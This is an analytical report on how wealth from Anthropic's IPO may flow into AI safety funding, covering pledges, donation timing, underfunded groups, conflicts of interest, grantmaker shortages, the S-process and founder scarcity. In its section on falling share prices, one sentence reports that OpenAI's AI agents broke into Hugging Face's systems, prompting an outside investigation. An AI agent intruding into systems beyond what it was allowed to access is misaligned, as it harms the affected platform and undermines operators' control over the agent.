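On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its first sale of shares to the public, known as an initial public offering (IPO), at $83 a share. The month before, it had said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The table shows the value of those shares at the offering price, using figures and estimates from Canelakes' *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

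| Source | Value at $83 a share | What binds the giver | When large gifts could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Nothing legally | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Shares pledged by employees | about $20 billion | Terms of a company programme | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Company match for employees | about $46 billion | Terms of the same programme | Mostly spring 2027 |
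| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | A company-owned fund already has the shares | No timetable |

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 a share, the 80% they have pledged to give away is worth $112 billion. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that they can give away most of their shares and keep their influence. A founder who retains 2% of their original holding still helps direct a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. This removes one common reason for founders to delay giving, though the usual reason is that they are busy.

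About half the staff take part in a programme that adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. Many are likely to use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor hands over the shares and gets any tax deduction straight away, and the charity pays out grants later on the donor's advice. The law sets no annual minimum for these grants.

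Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts as an example of what the fund might pay for. Safety research is a poor candidate because the company keeps it in-house, given that it also has commercial value.

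Most of this stock can't be sold yet because of lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders from selling for a period after an IPO. For most holders, the lock-up lasts up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027, but it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up can last a year, although they could be able to sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

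A hypothetical early employee has pledged 10,000 shares. At $83 each they are worth $830,000, and a three-for-one match brings the total to $3.32 million, which a newspaper would report as *pledged*. Hardly any of it is *saleable* until spring. In June she moves the shares into a donor-advised fund. The $3.32 million is then *donated*, since she can't take it back, but no working charity has received any of it. That autumn she recommends $300,000 for an AI safety nonprofit and $1 million for malaria nets, and leaves the rest for later. The *AI safety money* is $300,000, or 9% of the pledged total.

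AI safety will compete with many other causes for these gifts. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities for cash transfers and wild animal welfare preparing for new donors. Anthropic's corporate commitments so far include $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship placing early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. It has also committed $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that advocates AI safeguards, which is the closest of the four to AI safety.

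Nobody can confidently forecast what share of the new giving will go to AI safety, but it wouldn't have to be large to match current funding. If the founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, slightly more than all the funders above gave in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. One percent of that would match Coefficient's own AI grants in 2025.

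### Is a dollar worth more before the windfall?

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued in December 2025 that donors who shared the outlook of many Anthropic employees should give sooner. He normally gives away half his income and was considering using some of his savings to give more. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces much of the later discussion among effective altruists to his argument.

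Kaufman imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all this year, so that the charity has $1.2 million and then $10 million, or give half each year, so that it has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's budget by 9% if given this year but by only 1% if given next year.

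The advantage of giving early depends on how quickly the charity runs out of good uses for money. If every doubling of its budget in a year did the same amount of good, the $100,000 would achieve nearly nine times as much this year as next. If the good done were proportional to the square root of the budget, it would achieve about three times as much. If the charity could use its ten-millionth dollar as well as its first, the timing would make no difference.

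Kaufman also thought organisations would soon be short of capacity rather than money, because programmes take time to grow. Early money can pay for that growth. A fellowship that hires a second manager in January 2027 may be able to use a large gift in June, but one that waits for the gift before hiring will spend the following months recruiting.

He listed ways he could be wrong: Anthropic might fail, the IPO might take years, or its employees might want to fund other things. The IPO came before June 2027, the median date on the prediction market he cited. A small donor deciding in December 2026 therefore has a stronger reason to give before the lock-ups end than one deciding a year earlier, at least to charities that Anthropic's staff are likely to support.

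Large funders weaken the argument for giving early when they act on it. If Coefficient expects new donors to pay for much of the field in 2028, it can spend more of its own money in 2026, which reduces the difference in funding between the two years. Pollard quotes Berger saying in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. The best early opportunities for small donors are therefore probably groups that Coefficient doesn't support but new donors probably will. If neither will support a group, its funding is likely to be much the same next year, so donors have no reason to hurry on this argument.

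### Who could stay short of money

Good Ventures, as a private foundation, can't give to political campaigns, and neither can donor-advised funds. Anthropic has also ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so people who want to support candidates have to use their own taxed money. Transformer counted $401,250 from Anthropic employees to four candidates who favour AI safety rules, and one safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than a year's income, to such causes. With Anthropic's own $40 million as well, political advocacy isn't severely short of money, but it draws on a far smaller pool than research does.

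**Groups calling for a pause.** Anthropic's employees are unlikely to pay for campaigns to stop their own work. Transformer expects PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to receive little of their money. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A simpler explanation is that Coefficient's staff think a pause campaign is a poor use of money. Either way, the group goes without Coefficient's funding. These organisations have one wealthy sympathiser, Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The fund that distributes his money expected to give about $30 million in 2026, under 2% of the total above.

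Many policy groups outside the United States don't want to appear under American influence, so new wealth from shares in a San Francisco company won't help them much. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* estimates that there are probably more than 20 such think tanks that Good Ventures isn't funding, or isn't funding fully.

The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it has usually been stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations. METR can still raise what it needs, but a less famous evaluator with the same rules could find fundraising much harder.

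Individuals and small projects, such as a researcher who wants six months' salary after a fellowship, may see little of the new wealth unless small grants grow too. Coefficient's 226 published grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund, an online platform where individuals recommend grants, made 234 that averaged about $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund recommended nearly $7 million a year in 2023–2024. By the Bulletin's estimate, that had fallen to roughly $3 million, though the fund hadn't reported its payouts for a long time.

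### Paying the people who check your employer

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and led work on the company's February 2026 safety policy. That policy recommends that large AI developers commission outside reviews from bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has noted that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do these reviews.

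Critics of this funding say that donors may favour groups that don't threaten the company, and that the public may stop trusting groups that take the money even if their work is honest. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, quoted one commenter who warned that opponents could portray these groups as a "lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

The complaint about favouritism could be right even if every donor acts in good faith. An engineer might join Anthropic because she thinks a careful company at the frontier makes AI safer, and later fund research on making frontier models safer for the same reason. If five hundred colleagues did the same, their donations might all reflect the same opinion, rather than the independent bets that Coefficient asked for. The funding would be even less independent if they all let Coefficient decide where it went.

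There are some good replies to the objection about conflicts of interest. A malaria charity doesn't review Anthropic, so the objection hardly applies to a large part of the expected giving. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry, which they understand far better than global poverty. But he also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry faces some form of accountability. Safety nonprofits already depend heavily on one couple who invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it.

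Rules about donations can deal with the cruder conflicts of interest. Policies vary widely. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI have published no policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Evaluators have the strongest case for METR's approach, because other people must be able to trust their judgements. For a fellowship or an interpretability group, it would probably be enough to cap the share of income from any one company's staff and publish who gave what. Neither measure helps the pause campaigners, because the donors disagree with them.

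### If AI share prices fall

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later. The fall cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $32 billion, roughly 60 times what the funders in the first table gave to AI safety in 2025.

A lasting fall in the value of AI companies would hit several funders at once. Anthropic's founders and staff hold its shares, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, which is itself spending heavily on AI. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what investors think those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, is one example. OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Having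 ten donors protects a nonprofit if one loses interest, but gives it much less protection against a fall in AI stocks if all ten hold them.

Even a severe crash would leave a lot of money. If Anthropic fell 80% below its offering price, the founders' pledge would still be worth $22 billion, nearly three times what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014. But donors can hold back even when they still have billions, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022, and founders who had lost four-fifths of their fortunes might well wait for a recovery before giving. Organisations that had doubled their staff in the good years would then have to find money to pay people they had not needed in 2025.

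If AI shares crash, grantees should at least not face repayment demands like those that followed FTX's fraud. Anthropic sells a real product and took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately.

However, pledged donations are no safer than they were in 2022. A nonprofit that hires ten people because a donor has pledged shares to cover their salaries for five years is taking much the same risk as the Future Fund grantees who were still waiting for payment. It could avoid most of that risk by hiring only as many people as it can pay with cash in the bank or money from a donor-advised fund that has already sold the shares.

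## Are there too few grantmakers to spend the money well?

A foundation can't spend its money until someone decides where it should go. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising for grantmakers to make those decisions. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient routinely hired fewer grantmakers in its hiring rounds than it had planned, and that each unfilled position usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year.

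### What the work involves

The best-known part of the job is assessing applications. A grantmaker asks whether the idea makes sense, whether similar projects have failed, and whether these people can carry it out. *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), an 80,000 Hours career guide by a former Coefficient employee, gives the example of an applicant whose last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates. The applicant has since had anger management training and seems to get along with their new team. The grantmaker might talk to former colleagues, decide whether to take the risk, and hold back some of the money until the project reaches a milestone. After that, the grantmaker has to write up the case for whoever approves the grant.

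In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, that is about 11 hours per grant. The fund was receiving around 90 applications a month, so it had about two and a half hours for each application. Applicants wait much longer than that because their proposals spend most of the time in a queue. Astralis Foundation, which has about $10 million to give in autumn 2026 through its call for proposals *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, tells applicants to expect a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight.

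Renewing a grant can be much quicker, since the funder already knows the organisation. Some grantmakers spend longer on renewals because they want to change what the grantee does next. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy run a fellowship as well as doing research. The institute had already considered this, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

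Grantmakers can also start with a gap in the field and look for someone to fill it, which they call active grantmaking. For example, Muehlhauser wanted a credible scorecard rating AI companies. No one had sent him a good application for it, so his staff would have to work out what the project should be, find a founder, persuade that person to leave another job, and help them get started. Another example comes from a grantmaker who told 80,000 Hours about travelling abroad and persuading a researcher to leave a corporate job to help run a safety organisation.

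Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications or renewals. To free up staff time for it, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance projects. Open Philanthropy had warned applicants that it might pause the call if it lacked the staff to evaluate them. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious safety projects.

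### How much money each grantmaker directs

In March 2026 Hazell, who had just left Coefficient and was about to join Astralis, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Dividing the funders' totals in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* by his range gives:

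| | If there are 30 grantmakers | If there are 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (about $540 million) | $18 million each | $9 million each |
| 2026 (about $1.8 billion) | $60 million each | $30 million each |

Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient's published grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, so $30 million is about 17 grants, or one every three weeks. At Manifund's average of $26,000, the same sum would take about 1,150 grants, or more than 20 a week. The Long-Term Future Fund's staff each moved only about $5 million a year. Differences in dollars per grantmaker therefore reflect grant size more than effort.

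Most of the $30 million that a new hire moves in a year would probably have gone out later anyway, so the gain comes from spending it sooner. If a year's delay loses a tenth of the good the money would have done, the hire is worth about $3 million in that year. If it loses a third, the figure is $10 million. Both figures are many times a salary, but they assume that the new hire's grants are as good as the ones Coefficient would otherwise have made a year later. Kaufman's argument about giving before the Anthropic windfall and the short timelines that many people in the field now expect both suggest that delay could reduce the good done by quite a lot.

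Some opportunities also disappear if grantmakers don't act in time. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower or had fewer staff.

Jake Mendel, who joined Coefficient's technical safety team around late 2024, argues in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that an extra grantmaker affects more than the borderline proposals that would otherwise go unfunded. He spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals, for example by describing research Coefficient wants to fund and pitching it to promising researchers. A comment on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, another version of his post, credits him with funding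 dozens of projects in interpretability and theory, many by people who wouldn't otherwise have worked on safety. The commenter expects each new grantmaker to take over a neglected area in the same way.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than grant spending. Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks roughly doubled, or slightly more than doubled, between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Its AI safety grants rose from about $73 million to $400 million a year over the same period.

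### Could the existing grantmakers manage?

In a comment, the blogger Scott Alexander asked Muehlhauser about the funding gaps at METR, MATS and three other groups. Filling all five would take $50 million, more than the lower figure for a new hire's whole first year. One of Muehlhauser's explanations was that his staff couldn't look into every grantee's new needs every few months. This is fairly weak support for hiring, because Coefficient could let trusted grantees draw a larger sum without a new investigation.

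Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time evaluators, who spend a month or two allocating millions of dollars based on common-sense judgements about which organisations seem good and underfunded. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and he would like to know so that he can stop supporting it.

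Muehlhauser replied that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees were groups Coefficient was happy to fund generously. In a few cases he had private information that made him doubt the grant, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made it. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, while as far as he knew the fund almost always chooses among projects that apply to it. So part-timers may be good enough at judging applications, which is the easier task. The fund would still make some mistakes that Coefficient could prevent by sharing what it knows, as another commenter suggested.

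Another objection is that the field is too small to need more grantmakers. One commenter extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 people working on AI safety, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has about three organisations to look after. That seems manageable, particularly since many of those 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

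A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low, and that the number of people who *could* work on safety with funding matters more than the number who already do. The commenter was not convinced, because almost anyone could count as a potential safety worker, and added that if there is a lot of money and not much to fund, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

At $200,000 per person, the commenter's 28 workers cost $5.6 million a year, but 50 grantmakers sharing $1.8 billion would have $36 million each, enough for 180 people. Supporting the existing field can't use up that much money, so grantmakers have to find many new people and projects or pay for expensive things such as compute.

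Whether more grantmakers would help therefore depends on whether they can bring good projects into existence. Another commenter thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, and wanted much more evidence that active grantmaking works before joining a funder. The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. Muehlhauser reports strong success, much of it from founders outside Coefficient's usual networks. Hazell says many of the best examples he knows are too sensitive to publish. MATS, a favourite public example, got its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a students' side project. That supports funding small groups early, but the students had already thought of the programme.

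Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical funding for a year or two. But when his team looked for what it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent grants that were ready to make. More people to read applications would have done little about that shortage, but more grantmakers like Mendel, who can get researchers to propose something better, might have helped a lot.

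### Should they investigate less?

If staff time is scarce and money isn't, funders could spend less time on each grant. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 20 proposals of $1 million each in a year, or 40 if she halves the time she spends on each. Half the proposals are good, and she always recognises those. She catches nine in ten bad proposals with a careful investigation and six in ten with a quick one.

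| | Good grants | Bad grants | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 careful investigations | 10 | 1 | $11 million |
| 40 quick investigations | 20 | 8 | $28 million |

If bad grants are useless but harmless, the quick method does twice as much good for an extra $17 million. A fund with $100 million it can't spend should choose it, but the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't have afforded it in the summer of 2023. If bad grants do harm, the quick method is still better as long as each one does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as a good grant does good. All this assumes that another 20 proposals of similar quality exist, which Favaloro doubts.

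One person who replied to this suggestion had the impression that AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Less rigorous investigation seems right for research projects, where failure usually means a forgettable paper, but it is riskier in politics. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

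### Why funders don't just hire more people

Coefficient extended the deadline for its May 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications. It later told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post took this as proof that the shortage was imaginary, and accused organisations in the field of encouraging hopeless applications to make themselves look selective.

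The email said that the strongest candidates had experience of the field, good ideas for grants, and clear reasoning in a short written test. Many bright people don't have that experience yet, but Muehlhauser says that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university. He names four colleagues who were hired early in their careers and directed large sums in grants within 18 months. This makes it less plausible that almost none of the 1,500 applicants could learn the job.

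When a reader asked why Coefficient didn't offer the job to the runner-up, Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but wouldn't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers' time was scarce too. Critics said he should then hire more managers. That is a fair suggestion, but the natural candidates are experienced grantmakers. There are a few dozen of them in the world, and promoting one means fewer grants at first. Hazell also thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly.

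Funders have some reason to be cautious about hiring more grantmakers. A manager can read a new researcher's paper before it is published, but can't easily check a new grantmaker's opinion of a founder without repeating the interviews. Even a good grantmaker will face what 80,000 Hours calls adverse selection, meaning that some of the proposals she finds are neglected because other funders had good reasons to turn them down.

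Some grantmakers also leave because they see more gaps in the field than almost anyone and would rather fill one themselves. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra recalls that all three people who had worked on Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants left for other roles in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants and a colleague handled the smaller ones, until he moved to direct work and she moved to field-building. Cotra took over in autumn 2022 but almost immediately had to spend all her time on rescue grants for people who had lost FTX money. Normal work resumed only around late January 2023. The largest funder in the field therefore had very little capacity for new technical grants just when many researchers lost their other source of money.

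The Long-Term Future Fund had trouble with staff as well as money that year. Habryka said that very few competent people wanted to be full-time grantmakers, though many would do ten hours a week. Testing a part-timer's judgement takes as much of a manager's time as testing a full-timer's. If it takes 80 hours, a full-timer works that many hours in two weeks, while someone on ten hours a week takes eight weeks. Habryka found that part-timers also tended to leave sooner. He thought raising pay was difficult because donors worry about self-dealing when grantmakers are highly paid.

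### Regranting and the S-process

Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund used for most of its AI grants, is quick and avoids the hiring problem, because regrantors can keep their other jobs. But one person's enthusiasm may be enough to get a project funded. A commenter on *Announcing Manifund Regrants*, which introduced another regranting programme, had worked at the Long-Term Future Fund and seen FTX's regranting. They rather liked how the Long-Term Future Fund averaged several people's votes, and suggested that regrantors could lead small teams. Many of FTX's regrantors were also inactive, which shows that busy people don't always use the budgets they are given.

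The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method called the S-process, short for simulation process. Habryka, who helped build it, explained it to Austin Chen of Manifund in 2026. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications, rank them in the order they would fund them, and list how much they would give each. The funder then decides how much money to distribute according to each evaluator's list. Software shows which grants would result, and the funder can change the amounts or withdraw.

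Imagine two evaluators, Ann and Ben. Ann would give her first $100,000 to a security group, then up to $200,000 to a fellowship, then money to a think tank. Ben would start with up to $200,000 for the same fellowship and then fund a journal. The fellowship needs only $200,000 in total. If the funder divides the money equally between the two lists, the grants are:

| Total given | Security group | Fellowship | Think tank | Journal |
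|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The funder can see that the fourth $100,000 would go to the think tank and the journal, and may decide that neither is worth funding. The lists have to be long because someone else may already have given an evaluator's favourites all they need.

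Ann could try to exploit this. If she expects Ben to pay for the fellowship, she can leave it off her list and send more to the think tank. If Ben does the same, the fellowship gets nothing. Habryka therefore wants the funder to decide last, after reading the evaluators' reasons, so that a funder who notices the trick can send less money through Ann's list.

The S-process lets a donor use several people's judgement without setting up a foundation, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version takes a lot of work. It runs once a year, and every evaluator is supposed to read every application, sometimes hundreds of them. Habryka thinks this is absurd, since an evaluator who knows nothing about biodefence has little to add on applications in that field. Applicants fill in several overlapping forms. Chen, who has applied to the fund, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen.

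Habryka's organisation has since launched its own version, Lightcone Commons. When several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. Evaluators can specialise and may recommend groups that never applied. They receive 2% of the money that funders send through their recommendations, and the platform takes another 3%. An evaluator who attracts $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for good judgement without a permanent post, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what donors already like. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, an application has only four sections, which applicants can keep editing after they submit.

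Habryka doubts that grantmaking should be a full-time profession, because full-time grantmakers stop getting experience of the work they fund. Although he has a competing platform to promote, his concern is reasonable. But the S-process is less suited to the work Coefficient most wants staff for. An evaluator can suggest a new organisation during a round, but is less likely to spend months recruiting its founder and helping with its first hires.

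### Small grants, outside reviewers and general support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes up for its slow annual round with *speculation grants*. It lets trusted people give out some money at once and judges their choices later. In 2026 it stopped these grants for advocacy groups. Habryka guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million, and said about 25 organisations had been expecting these grants. Quick grants are useful to people who can't wait, but a sudden change in one fund's rules can badly hurt a grantee who depends on its money.

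Small grants also reach people whom large funders can't help. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* claims that most major funders have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a payment of $20,000 to someone abroad can need as much legal work as a payment of $2 million, so small grants are a poor way to spend a billion dollars, though they may work better as a way to find grantmakers. One commenter suggested letting more people start with tiny budgets and giving larger ones to those who choose well. Funders would need a few years to identify those people, unless they were willing to rely on early signs.

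Government research funders often send proposals to outside specialists, and AI safety funders could do more of this. Their staff would then not need to understand every technical idea, but many AI experts work for companies with an interest in the result or for groups that compete for the same grants. Someone also has to choose the reviewers and settle their disagreements. Outside review works better for judging a research proposal than for judging a founder's reputation, which people may discuss only with a grantmaker they trust.

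The quickest way to spend more is to give organisations with a good record several years of unrestricted funding and check on them less often. Coefficient could probably clear part of its queue this way without hiring anyone. But if it gave most of its money like this, newcomers would find it harder to get funding, and a good organisation could decline for years before a funder noticed.

How many permanent grantmakers to hire also depends on how long the money lasts. Chen (2026) begins *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a list written for a strategy meeting in October, by asking how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. After such a fall, a funder that had doubled its staff would have more grantmakers than it could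 afford, while evaluators paid a percentage would earn less. But the remaining grantmakers would have to choose between good projects again, as they did in 2023, and the case for quick investigations would be weaker.

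## Are founders, managers and operations staff scarcer than researchers?

An organisation that receives a grant to hire a researcher needs someone to write the job advert, read the applications, draw up a contract, run the payroll and meet the new researcher every week. At a small nonprofit the director may do most of this herself, so the organisation can be unable to grow even when it has money and good applicants.

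### How one vacancy can hold up many hires

Suppose one person can lead six others. A nonprofit has a director and two research managers, who lead twelve researchers between them. The director also handles contracts, payroll and recruitment, which leaves her time to lead only two people. If a head of operations took over that work, the director could lead that person and five research managers.

| Staff who report to the director | Most researchers the nonprofit can employ |
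|---|---|
| Two research managers | 12 |
| Two research managers and a head of operations | 12 |
| Three research managers, but she has time for only two | 12 |
| Three research managers and a head of operations | 18 |
| Five research managers and a head of operations | 30 |

The nonprofit has money for 18 more researchers and plenty of good candidates, but it can't take on any of them until it fills two other posts. Filling only one wouldn't help, so a director who considered the posts one at a time might fill neither. Without both, the nonprofit forgoes $3.6 million of research a year, at $200,000 per researcher, because it can't organise the work.

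The director could promote one of her researchers instead of looking for a third manager. The limit would still rise to 18 once she had a head of operations, but she would lose a researcher, probably one of her best. If the new manager could lead only three people well, the limit would be 15.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek draws partly on interviews with five senior operations professionals to name heads of operations and chiefs of staff as particularly scarce. She says filling one such post might let an organisation hire several researchers. According to slides from a 2024 talk by MATS, technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff also wanted "amplifiers", people who can manage and support others, more than "iterators", who are good at running experiments. Those with fewer than ten staff put iterators first, as a team of six can manage with one leader while a team of 20 needs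 three or four.

Joe Hajj, whose project appears in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, interviewed more than ten AI safety managers and found that new ones typically get no training. In another set of interviews in 2026, people who run organisations described researchers who had moved into management out of duty, and operations staff without operations experience whose work others had to correct. One six-year-old organisation had no record of how it had made its decisions, so a newcomer had to track down former staff and ask them. A good head of operations can fix many of these problems, but the benefit may be lost when she leaves if she hasn't written anything down.

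### The case for more founders

If existing organisations can't grow quickly, people could start new ones. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this in 2023 in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, soon after starting Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought the applicants could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one covered those who might need up to six months and decent mentorship.

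He had no solid method for this estimate, and he acknowledged being biased as a new founder. But his argument doesn't depend much on the exact number. Most of the people he had in mind would otherwise not have worked on safety, so the field would lose little of their time even if over half the new organisations failed. He suggested that funders offer a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for teams of up to five to do research for about a year. In 2023, a single full package might have used up the Long-Term Future Fund's entire reserve, but it would be a minor expense for the large funders of 2026.

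Hobbhahn also thought the field had to grow very fast. He compared the 100 to 500 people then working on alignment with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project, though the comparison is loose because most of the 130,000 built and ran factories. He thought existing organisations might grow tenfold in four years, but based on his AI forecasts, he thought the field needed to grow tenfold every two years, which means more than tripling every year. Rough counts suggest that the field, including organisations founded since then, has grown about tenfold since 2022, which is closer to the slower rate.

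He expected critics to reply that the field lacked research ideas and leaders. He answered that a new group could start by repeating or extending other people's work, and that its leaders would improve with practice. He didn't think operations staff were scarce, because Apollo had found plenty of good people who wanted those jobs.

Ajeya Cotra, then Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker focused on technical safety, replied that new organisations often brought more complications than academic grants, particularly if the founders were young. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a PhD. Some of the apparent shortage of founders may have been caution among funders. One commenter on Hobbhahn's article had led a machine-learning team in industry and then spent a year and a half on independent safety research.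 Many safety organisations had rejected him, and he said he had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy. He found a job through the discussion, though he might otherwise have founded an organisation.

Two years later, Ryan Kidd of MATS blamed status. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that AI safety researchers get more prestige than founders, and often better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers. In the technology industry, founders have much higher status. Kidd also thought that the people most worried about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, traits poorly suited to starting companies. Zurek adds that incubators and funders want founders with credibility, which people usually earn through research, but research programmes turn away most people whose strengths lie elsewhere.

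Kidd wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth of about 33% to 78% a year. He estimated that the number of working safety researchers was growing 25% a year, which would make it only six times larger after eight years. He acknowledged that he was a founder himself and had less evidence for his claims than he would have liked.

### Would more founders make things better?

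Kidd's main critic, who had assessed many applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed that many more people should start organisations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. The critic argued that if the goal were just to employ more people, they could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can hire many. But the critic doubted that this would help make AI safe, and thought that working at these companies had put many researchers under pressure to understate the danger.

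On this view, the people who started the best organisations had also written a lot and worked out their own understanding of the problem. That matters more in AI safety than in business, because a company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers, while a nonprofit with a bad research plan can continue for as long as a funder likes it. The critic guessed that young people encouraged to found "AI safety" start-ups would mostly end up selling AI companies practice environments for training their models, and that this would probably make things worse. Another commenter thought people easily overestimate the good they do by bringing in others, since newcomers tend to drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

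Kidd replied that founders should develop their ideas carefully, but could do so without publishing research or writing on forums. He knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold such training environments, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear.

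A count like Kidd's gives every organisation equal weight. OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the leading developers of the technology that safety researchers worry about. One case like that could outweigh dozens of modest successes. Hobbhahn argued that any group with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the frontier, which is a good reason not to worry much about small research nonprofits. That argument is less reassuring about companies that sell to frontier developers.

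They also disagreed about whether fast growth would lower the quality of the people in the field. Kidd thought programmes and funders could keep their standards high. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said measures of its fellows' technical ability had steadily risen. The critic thought the fellows had got worse, and claimed that half of them couldn't explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this didn't match his experience. The critic also pointed out that acceptance rates would fall if more people were learning to game the selection, and that ratings might rise because newer mentors cared mainly about machine-learning skill. Ratings by the same mentors over several years would be better evidence, but Kidd didn't give any.

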